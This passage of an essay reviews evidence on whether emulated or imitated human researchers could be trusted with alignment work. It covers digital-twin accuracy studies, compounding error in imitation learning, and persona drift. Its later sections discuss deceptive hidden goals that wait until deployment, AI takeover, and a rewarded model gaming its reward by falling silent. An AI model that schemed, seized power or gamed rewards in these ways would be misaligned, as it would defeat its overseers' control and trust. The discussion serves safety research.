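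Brief reminders of power are therefore weak evidence. Experiments that give people real control over others' money are more informative. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had volunteers act as leaders and divide payments between themselves and a group. Leaders with more followers, or more options to choose from, more often took extra money at the group's expense. Honest people took less at first, but power still affected them over time.

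Kelly See and colleagues studied judgment more directly in 2011. In a survey of working professionals, coworkers said that those with more power took less advice. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave people a sense of power in the laboratory, which suggests that the survey result is not only due to confident people rising to powerful positions. In one experiment, the people who felt powerful were also less accurate, which would be a serious fault in an emulated researcher.

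Character may matter as much as power. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral was not central to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. This supports choosing carefully whom to emulate, but it is hard to reconcile with Bendahan's finding about honesty. Neither result has been tested in a replication as large as Many Labs 3, and the stakes in both laboratories were tiny compared with control over advanced AI.

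An emulation could also be both powerful and helpless. A commenter on Wyeth's essay worried about people running emulations on private servers and doing whatever they like to them in secret. An emulated researcher whose advice influenced governments might still depend on one technician to keep her running, and that technician could threaten her in ways no adviser has had to face.

### Would a decent person stay decent?

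Wyeth expects that an ordinary, decent person whose emulation is comfortable and secure will remain decent. The crews give him some support, since everyone finished Mars-500 and the men on the space station came home with nearly the same priorities as before. One of his critics finds carefully chosen uploads much scarier than a long pause followed by a well-designed AI assistant, partly because power corrupts. Another argues that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would create bigger ones than ever. Wyeth replies that people would plan extensively for this before uploading became practical.

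The evidence supports Wyeth's view for about a year and a half of comfortable isolation with little power. The crews had passed medical and psychological screening, knew roughly when they would go home, and had no control over other people's fates. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would live through the length of Mars-500 in just over five days. After that, its makers would be relying on their trust in the person rather than on this evidence.

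A project that emulates researchers could avoid many of the dangerous conditions. Emulated researchers need not work alone, and a team copied from several different people would provide both company and disagreement. Its members should train with the people who will supervise them, as Basner and colleagues recommend for astronauts and mission controllers. The project could let an emulated researcher give advice but not carry it out, and could promise that her life would not end when she solved the problem. She would still be a copy, and would still know that someone else controls her hardware.

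An emulated researcher could also talk with people outside, but at high speeds this would slow her work a lot. If she normally runs at 100 times human speed and slows to human speed for one hour of conversation in each of her days, the other 23 hours take about 14 minutes of outside time. Each of her days then takes an hour and 14 minutes, and her overall speed falls from 100 times human speed to about 20. She would also need nearly 20 of these conversations every calendar day, more than any one friend could manage. At five times human speed, the same hour would reduce her overall speed only to 4.3. The people running a project that is racing other AI developers would be tempted to cancel the conversations.

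## How closely can a trained model imitate a particular person?

A project could start making an imitated researcher today, because it would need no scanner or preserved brain. Developers would begin with a language model, which can already write in many people's styles, and give it information about one person. The quickest way is to put an interview transcript or several hundred survey answers into the prompt, with an instruction to respond as that person would. If there is too much material to fit, as with ten years of messages, software can search it and insert only the passages relevant to the current question. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on the person's words or choices.

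Researchers often call a model trained to imitate a particular person a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions as that person would, and acknowledges that every twin loses something because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Most tests so far have used questionnaires.

### Scoring a copy against the person's own consistency

People do not always give the same answer twice, so a fair test of a model's imitation has to account for how consistently people repeat their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes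 and circumstances, took a personality test and played games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later. A language model read each interview transcript and answered the same questions in that person's place.

The 2024 version became known for a score of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this meant the model matched people's answers 85 percent as often as those people matched their own answers two weeks later, not that it got 85 percent of the answers right. A model given only demographic facts, such as age and gender, scored about 70 percent on the same scale.

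Park and colleagues have since revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives their results for the General Social Survey. The last column shows each score divided by the participants' own retest score.

| Source of the answers | Matched the person's answer | Share of retest score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
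| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model, also fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

This measure is generous, since giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 percent (second row) without any knowledge of the individuals. The interviews did help, adding about nine points over demographic facts. But deleting 80 percent of each transcript lowered the score by only 2.3 points, so ten times as much of the same kind of interview might not produce a much better copy.

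A model can also score 100 percent without being a perfect copy. Suppose a person answers yes to a question 90 percent of the time, at random. Her answers on two occasions will match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicts yes will match her first answer 90 percent of the time, for a relative score of about 110 percent (0.9 / 0.82). The retest is a useful benchmark, but a copy could reach it and still get some of her stable opinions wrong.

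### How a good average can hide the individual

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions, so that anyone could build and test digital twins of them. The first twins reached 72 percent accuracy on questions held back from them, which was 88 percent of the accuracy people achieved in matching their own earlier answers when retested. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

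Peng and colleagues calculated accuracy from the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's length. Twins scored 74.8 percent with all 500 answers and 74.6 percent with only demographic facts. The same model scored 73.4 percent with no personal information. Even random answers scored 62.9 percent.

They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers on each question, which shows whether people who gave high answers had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The average for the full twins was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone.

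The two measures can give different results. Suppose five researchers rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to delay a paper to recheck a result that looks right. One model predicts 5 for everyone, and another predicts one point too high for each researcher.

| Researcher | Own answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 6 |
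| Dev | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Eva | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Average error | | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | | 83% | 83% |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

Both models are off by an average of one point on a scale that spans six points, so both are 83 percent accurate. But the first captures nothing about how these people differ. It does well on Chloe and Dev, who are typical, and badly on Ana. She would hardly ever recheck anything, which anyone choosing whom to trust with a safety proof would want to know.

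Real twins behave more like the first model. Peng and colleagues found that twins varied less than people did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when models filled in a personality questionnaire after reading a person's Facebook posts. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait and often failed at one or both extremes. Giving them more posts did not reliably help. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current ones may do better.

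This is a problem for a project that copies people because they are exceptional. If it chose someone for unusual honesty or philosophical skill, a copy that was closer to average would lack that quality while still looking fairly accurate overall.

The revised study by Park and colleagues is more encouraging. Their best simulations agreed with the person on 73 percent of questions and with an uninformed simulation on 64 percent, so they were closer to the person than to the generic answer. Their newer model may explain part of the difference between the studies, though Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. The questions probably mattered too, because Park's interviews covered many of the same parts of life as the survey. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four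 in ten more. Peng and colleagues asked about newer and stranger things, as alignment research would.

### A model trained on choices

The model Centaur learned from what people did in experiments instead of what they said about themselves. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the language model Llama on about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments (*Centaur*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). Centaur adapts to a particular person only by reading the choices they have already made in the current experiment, and then predicts their next one.

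For people not in its training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice they made. Llama without the extra training assigned 56 percent, and models that psychologists had designed for each experiment assigned 57 percent. Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama did on kinds of problems missing from Centaur's training, such as logical reasoning.

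Critics doubt that Centaur has learned how people think. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always press J. A model that understood the order would have predicted J every time. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of responses. It predicted them even better with the true instructions, so it was also using those. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls this a path towards a model of "behavior sans cognition".

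*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) raises the problem that a model can predict a person's choices well but fail to behave like them when it acts by itself. This matters more for a working copy, because an imitated researcher would have to continue from its own choices all day. In one game, a player chooses between two slot machines, and halfway through the better machine becomes the worse one. A rule that repeats the player's last choice will predict most choices correctly, but it may never switch machines when it plays by itself. Centaur had a milder form of this fault: it predicted the next choice well, but when it continued from its own choices it adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. This comparison was with a standard model of learning, not a person. Centaur also departed from human behaviour in a card-sorting test and in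 a second slot-machine game, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play in that second game.

Starting from a better language model may not make the imitation closer. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues tested how well models predicted the choices of 208,021 people in experiments. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, made the predictions slightly worse. The gap was wider in newer models, and among the widest in reasoning tasks. One likely reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, whereas people make characteristic mistakes. Peng and colleagues likewise found that digital twins had factual knowledge that the people they imitated lacked.

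A copy that avoids its original's mistakes could be a better researcher. But its good judgment would come from the language model, so the original's record would be no reason to trust the copy. The effect isn't inevitable, since extra training made Centaur more human-like even on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

### Do the copies share people's values?

The games for real money come closest to testing values, because players had to act, for example by deciding how much money to share with a stranger or risk on trusting one. The interviews and surveys did not help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, Park and colleagues' best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group average for everyone missed by 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21. The simulations with the most information were slightly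 worse than those with only demographic facts at telling generous players from selfish ones.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The 2026 experiments by Binz and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding a person's age, education, questionnaire answers and similar facts to the prompt made almost no difference to predictions of that person's choices, though these facts gave much less detail than a two-hour interview would. Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations on questions where one answer looks more respectable than another, and some signs that the twins favored the more respectable answer.

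A copy made from a researcher's essays and interviews could therefore inherit her account of her values without her willingness to make sacrifices for them. The case of EVR, a man who could pass tests of social knowledge while his life fell apart, shows how wide the gap between describing good conduct and practicing it can be in a living person.

Copies also have trouble with moral and practical questions that the person has never considered. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped build agents to represent their preferences, then compared the agents' responses to largely unfamiliar scenarios with their own. How closely the agents matched them varied a lot between people and scenarios, and they matched better where the description of the person mattered less. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because people had no settled view to copy.

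### Has anyone imitated a researcher at work?

Language models could sound like a particular expert as early as GPT-3. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. Twenty-five experts on Dennett tried to pick his real answer to each question from a set of five. They succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing and the 80 percent the experimenters had predicted.

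Friends can be fooled too, at least briefly. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a copy of one of the paper's authors from ten years of messages. In each of 20 rounds, a friend or colleague chatted by text with both the author and the copy for up to ten minutes, on a topic such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The friends and colleagues identified the author in 13 rounds, a result that guessing could explain. With so few rounds, the result is also consistent with their being right four times out of five, and the rules discouraged personal questions. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe another test, in which current methods failed to convince a volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

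Neither result shows that a copy would make the same decisions as the person. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, came closer with a benchmark built from the publications of 217 AI researchers. The models were given a researcher's earlier papers and had to predict how that person would approach a later problem on a different topic. Another language model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the researcher's real introduction and habits of thought.

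Giving the models the researcher's earlier papers helped surprisingly little. Qwen-3 scored 3.41 for similarity to what the researcher wrote when it had no history, 3.33 with the researcher's earlier papers, and 3.19 with a stranger's papers. The models evidently distinguished one researcher's record from another's, but their default approach was already about as close to the researcher's own. The history did help them avoid methods the researcher had criticised, raising Qwen-3's score on that measure from 3.62 to 3.83. Models may learn what a researcher dislikes more easily than what she thinks is worth trying.

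Published papers are also a poor record of judgment. Authors write the introduction once they know how the work turned out, and they rarely mention the ideas they dropped. *MirrorMind* (2025) tests whether a model shown a scientist's recent papers can pick the next one from ten candidates. A model could often do this by recognising the subject, without knowing why the scientist chose it.

Phones give a more continuous record of what a person does. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein et al., 2026) used a month of phone activity from each of 20 people, about 360,000 actions in all, to train a separate model for each person. Each model predicted the person's next series of actions from what they had just been doing. About 17 percent of all predictions matched what the person did well, compared with 26 percent of the predictions the models were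 most confident in.

That is impressive when a person might do thousands of things next, but the actions were things like opening an app or scrolling through a page. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a model imitates one researcher's decisions through weeks of a project, including which experiments she cancels and which results she doesn't believe. Such a test would need a record of the options she rejected, made while she was still unsure. It would also have to let the model continue from its own decisions, because correcting it at every step could hide how far it was drifting from what she would do.

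### Predicting the brain as well as the words

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses training a model on brain activity to get past surface behaviour. Thiergart, one of the participants, suspected that models about the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5 could do this, and that the main constraint would be a shortage of good recordings of active brains. Dalrymple thought it would work a little better than imitating words, because the recordings carry more information about the process that produces the words. For example, two reviewers might write "I am not convinced" for different reasons, and their brain activity might reflect that difference.

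*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) reports that models can now predict human brain activity in various conditions. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better after training, even though it had trained only on choices. Learning to match behaviour may therefore make a model's processing somewhat more brain-like, but a statistical match with a scan is weak evidence that the model and the brain work alike.

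Dalrymple's main point was that brain recordings, like words, are still examples, and a model has to generalise from them. For example, a researcher might have reviewed 200 papers and rejected every one that lacked a control experiment. She may care about controls themselves, or she may care about whether the conclusion follows, if the two always went together in those papers. Both rules fit her record, so the record can't show which one she uses. If the next paper has flawless controls but a conclusion that does not follow, an imitator will accept or reject it according to which rule its training method happened to favour.

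If the scan has captured the mechanism that produces her reviews, engineers can run the emulation on the new paper without having to guess which rule she follows. Dalrymple therefore calls such a prediction a deduction, while an imitator can only extrapolate from past cases. He argued that with a complete enough scan, the biases of any machine learning used in the process would no longer affect the result.

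That last claim assumes the scan captures a great deal. Modellers would still have to learn from examples how a neuron of a given shape and chemistry responds, and they could generalise wrongly there too. But a neuron probably receives familiar kinds of signals even when the researcher is reading an unfamiliar paper, so a rule learned from ordinary neurons would be applied to cases closer to its examples than a rule about her reviews would be. This advantage shrinks if the emulation runs under unusual conditions, such as without hormones.

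Sandberg was less worried about the difference. He cited Dennett's idea that the simplest way to fake many of a thing's properties is to be that thing, and proposed checking whether a copy's responses have the same causes as they would in a biological brain. The digital twins are a reason for caution about Dennett's idea, because giving the popular answer to a survey question is simpler than having the person's opinions. The idea can therefore only help if the tests are much harder than surveys.

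### Wyeth's plan to withdraw the brain data

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth tries to make an imitator learn the mechanism. He starts from an objection by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares an imitator to an alien actress playing a human. The actress may need to be cleverer than the person to predict what the person will do, and nobody knows what she would do in situations her training didn't cover.

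The objection depends on the difference between acting as a researcher would and predicting what she will do. Running a simulation of her once produces one thing she might plausibly write. Estimating the probability that she would write a particular sentence could take a vast number of runs, because nearly all of them would produce a different one. Training an imitator normally requires those probabilities, so it may reward a predictor that is more powerful than the researcher and works differently from her.

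Wyeth proposes making the prediction easier by giving the model detailed recordings from the person's brain and body, along with the situation they are in. If this information completely determined the person's next action, predicting the action would be no harder than simulating it. With good enough data, training might then produce a straightforward simulation rather than the alien actress.

A recording made just before the researcher types "reject" may already contain her decision, so the model could predict the word without learning how she reached it. To prevent this, Wyeth would supply increasingly outdated recordings as training went on. The first might show her brain a tenth of a second before she acted, and later ones ten seconds before, then several minutes. To keep predicting well, the model would have to do more and more of the thinking itself.

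The longer the delay, the more the person may be influenced by events since the recording. If the recording is an hour old, she may have read an email in the meantime, and the model would need its contents too. Wyeth calls this the biggest obstacle to the plan. The data must include everything that reaches the person, or the model will start modelling the rest of the world as well, so the training would need a very carefully constructed environment. He does not know how hard that would be. It would be especially hard for research, where a judgment can take weeks to form and depends on colleagues, papers and failed experiments.

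Another difficulty is that the recordings would be short. Stanford plans 140 hours of imaging per person, which is only three and a half working weeks. A researcher might make only a few difficult decisions in that time, and perhaps none in which honesty would conflict with her interests.

Wyeth also insists on training the imitator from scratch instead of fine-tuning a large existing model, so that it is unlikely to begin much smarter than the person if the other precautions fail. Another reason to train from scratch is that the digital twins' answers stayed closer to the underlying model's than to the person's. But today's imitators also get their language and their knowledge of the world from that underlying model. Centaur's training, for example, added only 0.15 percent to the size of Llama. An imitator trained from scratch would have to learn English, mathematics and the person's conscience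 from the same few weeks of recordings.

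## Do an imitator's small errors grow?

An emulated researcher would have to build on its own earlier decisions, which few tests of digital twins require. If it accepts a faulty lemma on Monday, it will spend Tuesday on a draft that the original researcher would have thrown out, and its training data has no examples of what she would do with that draft. The emulation's own mistake has caused what engineers call distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use.

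### How one mistake leads to more

In imitation learning, the demonstrator is the person whose actions the system learns to reproduce. Ross and Bagnell worked out how much an imitator's mistakes can cost, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from that result. Suppose a task has T steps, and the imitator's average error rate is e per step in the situations the demonstrator meets. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the imitator would make eT mistakes on average. In the worst case, though, the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations, where it gets every remaining step wrong. Each mistake can then cost up to T steps, so the expected total is at most

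eT × T = eT²

Suppose a project involves 1,000 decisions and the imitator's error rate averages 0.0001 per decision. Without compounding, it makes 0.1 mistakes per project, or one in every ten projects. With compounding, one mistake can make every later decision wrong, and the average can reach 100 mistakes per project if all the risk falls on the first decision, because one project in ten is then wrong from start to finish. If the risk is the same at every decision, the first mistake, if there is one, comes about halfway through on average, and the average is about 48 mistakes per project.

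| Decisions in the project | Expected mistakes if errors do not compound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 (all of them) |

Some tasks are this unforgiving, but in most research, mistakes can be corrected. A colleague may spot the bad lemma, or a later experiment may fail and prompt a check of the earlier work. If each mistake spoils only ten decisions before the work returns to normal, the 1,000-decision project has about one bad decision on average. The length of this recovery matters as much as the error rate, and tests that score single answers can't measure it.

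### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers first train the imitator on the demonstrator's recorded actions. They then let it act and record the situations it gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes. The demonstrator says what she would have done in each, the engineers add her answers to the data and retrain the imitator, and the cycle repeats. The imitator gradually learns how she would recover from situations she would never have reached herself.

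With enough rounds, the expected cost is about

u × e × T

plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here e is the error rate in the situations the imitator actually meets, and u is the most that one wrong step can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always repair the damage within five steps, the 1,000-decision project has about 0.5 mistakes plus the constant. If she can't repair it, u can be as large as T and the method may gain nothing. An imitated researcher who publishes a dangerous technique has made a mistake of this kind.

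DAgger worked well in a kart-racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.*, where a demonstrator can label thousands of situations quickly. Research takes much longer to correct, since the original researcher might need a week to decide what she would have done with an unfamiliar draft. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of correction rounds that grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. A copy working at 100 times her speed would produce over three months' worth of such drafts every day.

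### When recorded behaviour is enough

For years, theorists expected poor results from behaviour cloning because of the eT² result. Behaviour cloning trains a model only on recorded actions, without later corrections. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that it can do much better when trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to what the demonstrator did. Language models are normally trained with this loss too.

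The proof considers whole runs of a task instead of single steps. The imitator and the demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Training with the logarithmic loss limits this chance over a whole run, and the limit does not get worse as the run gets longer. Suppose there is enough data to guarantee an error rate of about 0.0001 per step under the older analysis. That analysis then gives a limit of 100 mistakes in 1,000 steps, while the newer one gives a limit of about 0.8 for the same data.

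The experiments matched the theory. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to its demonstrator. Results for generating text were similar but less clear.

The theory would fit an imitated researcher less well, because its strongest version assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. People seem to act partly at random, and for such demonstrators the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length. Each demonstration is also a complete run of the task. If a run is a whole research project, a person might supply a few dozen in a career.

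The theory also assumes that one of the models the training can produce matches the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when none does in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. In unfavourable cases, ordinary training then produces a model whose error grows with the length of the sequence, even though a much better model was available. By their measure, the best model's error might be 0.0001 and that of the model produced by training around 0.1 after 1,000 steps. No method that simply adds up a score for each step can avoid this growth in general. Another method can, but it takes an impractical amount of computing.

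An imitated researcher would almost certainly be in this position. Her decisions depend on conversations nobody recorded and papers she half remembers, so a model given only her emails and reviews, however many, cannot match her exactly.

Errors can grow faster still when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force in a robot's arm, instead of choices from a list. An imitator will never apply exactly the right force, though it can choose exactly the right word. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, 2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where disturbances normally die away. An error that grows by 5 percent a step, for example, is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. Their proof uses two systems that look alike in the demonstrator's data but need different corrections. The imitator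 can't tell which system it is in, and if it copies the demonstrator well, it will make one of them unstable.

The result covers imitators that respond smoothly and predictably to what they observe. Simchowitz and colleagues found that methods already popular in robotics, such as committing to several actions at a time, can avoid the problem in their test system. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. Writing consists of discrete words, so the result matters less for a copy that only writes than for one that predicts continuous brain activity or controls laboratory equipment.

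### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The guarantees so far all assume that the imitator can learn from many separate runs of the same task, which real work doesn't offer. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops this assumption. Its imitator has a single unbroken history, starts with no knowledge of the demonstrator, and can hand any decision back to her.

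The imitator weights a large collection of models of the demonstrator by how well each has predicted her so far. At each step it uses only the models with the most weight, and it gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

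| | Accept | Reject | Ask the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If either model is right, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking for help than the demonstrator would be to take it. As the imitator learns, the remaining models' predictions become more similar, so it asks for help less often. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a toy problem in which a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices stop suiting them. The imitator began with about half a million models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. At most steps, no client needed anything.

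The main theorem concerns any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted the whole time, such as the release of an unsafe system. Such an event also has a limited probability when the imitator acts, and the limit shrinks towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. A second theorem shows that the imitator's chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time, although it may never stop asking altogether. The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

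- One of the imitator's models is exactly right about the demonstrator.
- The engineers set the cut-off for ignoring a model well below the weight that the correct model had at the start, which they have to guess.
- The demonstrator is available whenever the imitator asks.
- The world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether she or the imitator chose it.

Cohen and colleagues accept that the first assumption is often unrealistic. The last assumption would also be hard to satisfy, because people may well treat a copy differently from the woman they used to work with.

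The limit is also extremely loose. With 1,000 decisions between two options, a starting weight of 1 percent on the correct model, and a cut-off of 0.1 percent, the formula rules out an event only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing it starts with more than half a million zeros after the decimal point. The travel agent's imitator did far better than that, so the method is probably safer than the theorem guarantees. The theorem matters because it shows that a guarantee of this kind is possible without restarts.

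Even a perfect guarantee would show only that the imitator acts as the demonstrator would in the same position. If five years of influence over governments would corrupt the demonstrator, corruption isn't unlikely for them, and the theorem doesn't protect against it in the imitator. In the argument for trusting a copy, the theorem supports the premise that the copy is like the original, but not the premise that the original is trustworthy.

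### Is a very good imitator safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation. Since training pushes an advanced imitator to be indistinguishable from a person, anyone who predicts such a disaster needs to explain carefully how it would happen. Cohen and Hutter think systems trained to pursue long-term goals are far more dangerous, and they want regulators to treat the two differently.

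Cohen and Hutter answer six such accounts, several of which start from the worry that a predictor may have to be cleverer than the person it predicts. Yudkowsky has argued that excellent prediction requires decisions about what to think about. Some part of the model would make these decisions in pursuit of accuracy, and more power helps with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to believe it could affect the outside world. Its past choices have affected only the calculation that contains it, so the simplest theory that fits its experience is that its world ends when the model outputs its prediction. They add that a model may work out a plan in order to predict what a person will do, but working out a plan is different from carrying it out.

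In another account, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a hidden part of the model has its own goals. It imitates faithfully during training and waits for a chance to act once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's only useful job during training would be to let the honest imitation through. A fixed "yes" would do that equally well, so further training should gradually remove the hidden part. They are less confident in this reply because it depends on how engineers build the model.

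These replies make a secret plot inside the imitator look unlikely. They do less to settle what a predictor cleverer than the researcher will do in situations her records don't cover. Even without a plot, it may continue her record in a way that fits everything she wrote but that she would have hated. Her good character also doesn't restrain the predictor's extra ability, which later training could turn to other uses.

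The claim that no human has ever controlled humanity also counts against the argument, because it means no training data show what people do with such power. An imitator that acquired it would have to extrapolate, and might do so from a modest researcher's emails or from everything the underlying model has read about emperors. An imitator that behaves like its original would not seize power, but some of the research plans would give it a great deal, for example by letting its conclusions set an AI's goals.

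Another objection is that copying an adult's recorded actions may not copy the way she learns. If she spent a year studying a new branch of mathematics, she would gain new ideas and give up some old ones. A model trained on her past reviews might learn the same mathematics the way a language model does and end up with different convictions. An emulation with invented learning rules would have a similar fault.

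Defenders can reply that a long enough record of the demonstrator would include many cases of her changing her mind, so a good predictor could learn how she does it. The 2022 theorem also allows her behaviour to depend on her whole history, which covers learning. But one of the imitator's models must then learn exactly as she does, which makes the theorem's least realistic assumption even harder to satisfy.

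Avoiding extinction is also much less than the research plans need, because they depend on the copy's judgment as well as its good intentions.

### Rewarding an imitator for results

Developers would be tempted to improve an imitated researcher by rewarding it for useful results. To stop the reward from changing the imitator too much, developers often add a penalty for departing from the original imitation. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; final version published 2025) explains why this penalty can fail.

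The penalty is larger for behaviour that the imitator was less likely to produce. If the imitator gave an action a probability of p and the rewarded system always takes it, the penalty is ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the original would never invent data. A careful imitator might still give inventing data a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a new kind of laboratory, to allow for uncertainty about what the original would do there. If the rewarded system then always invents data, its penalty is 6.9. With an allowance of 10, it can take any single action to which the imitator gave a probability above about 1 in 22,000.

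The system can misbehave repeatedly without running out of allowance, because the imitator's own predictions adapt after the first few steps. An author who has just invented data is likely to do it again, so most of the penalty comes at the start and continuing adds little. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal imitator. Such an imitator can't rule out that the demonstrator behaves normally until some new event and then pursues reward single-mindedly, because that theory fits all the past data. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the imitator gives the theory enough weight for a rewarded system to exploit it with little penalty. More data help very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

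Cohen and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral, play both the teacher and the student in a conversation. They trained the teacher with rewards for cheerful replies from the student and limited its total penalty to 10 or 20. An empty reply counted as neutral, which was better than a gloomy one. With the limit at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The teacher incurred most of the penalty in the first few turns. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and picked the unrewarded teacher's as better 89 percent of the time.

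Few real teachers would keep ignoring a student who said "I didn't want to bother you". Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data looked like this. The system stayed close to the imitator by the chosen measure but still did something the people who produced the data would hardly ever do. Silence is a mild failure, and the experiment did not test what the theory predicts about seeking power.

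The proposed remedy is the cautious imitator from the 2022 theorem. It gives no action more probability than the demonstrator would, provided the correct model is still among those it consults. It therefore gives zero probability to anything she would never do, and the rewarded system can't take such an action however much reward it would bring. Nobody has found a practical way to build a cautious imitator for a large language model.

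### Losing an assigned character

Language models already lose the characters people give them. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when a LLaMA model talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a suspected cause, which is that the instruction setting the character comes at the start of the conversation and loses influence as more text follows it. A tendency to agree with the user may add to the problem, particularly for characters who depart from what people expect. A reviewer valued for her stubbornness might therefore be especially hard to imitate over a long conversation.

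A model imitating a person usually drifts back to its default behavior. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that this drift increases as the dialogue gets longer. The method it tests also preserves a person's broad political outlook better than their unusual opinions.

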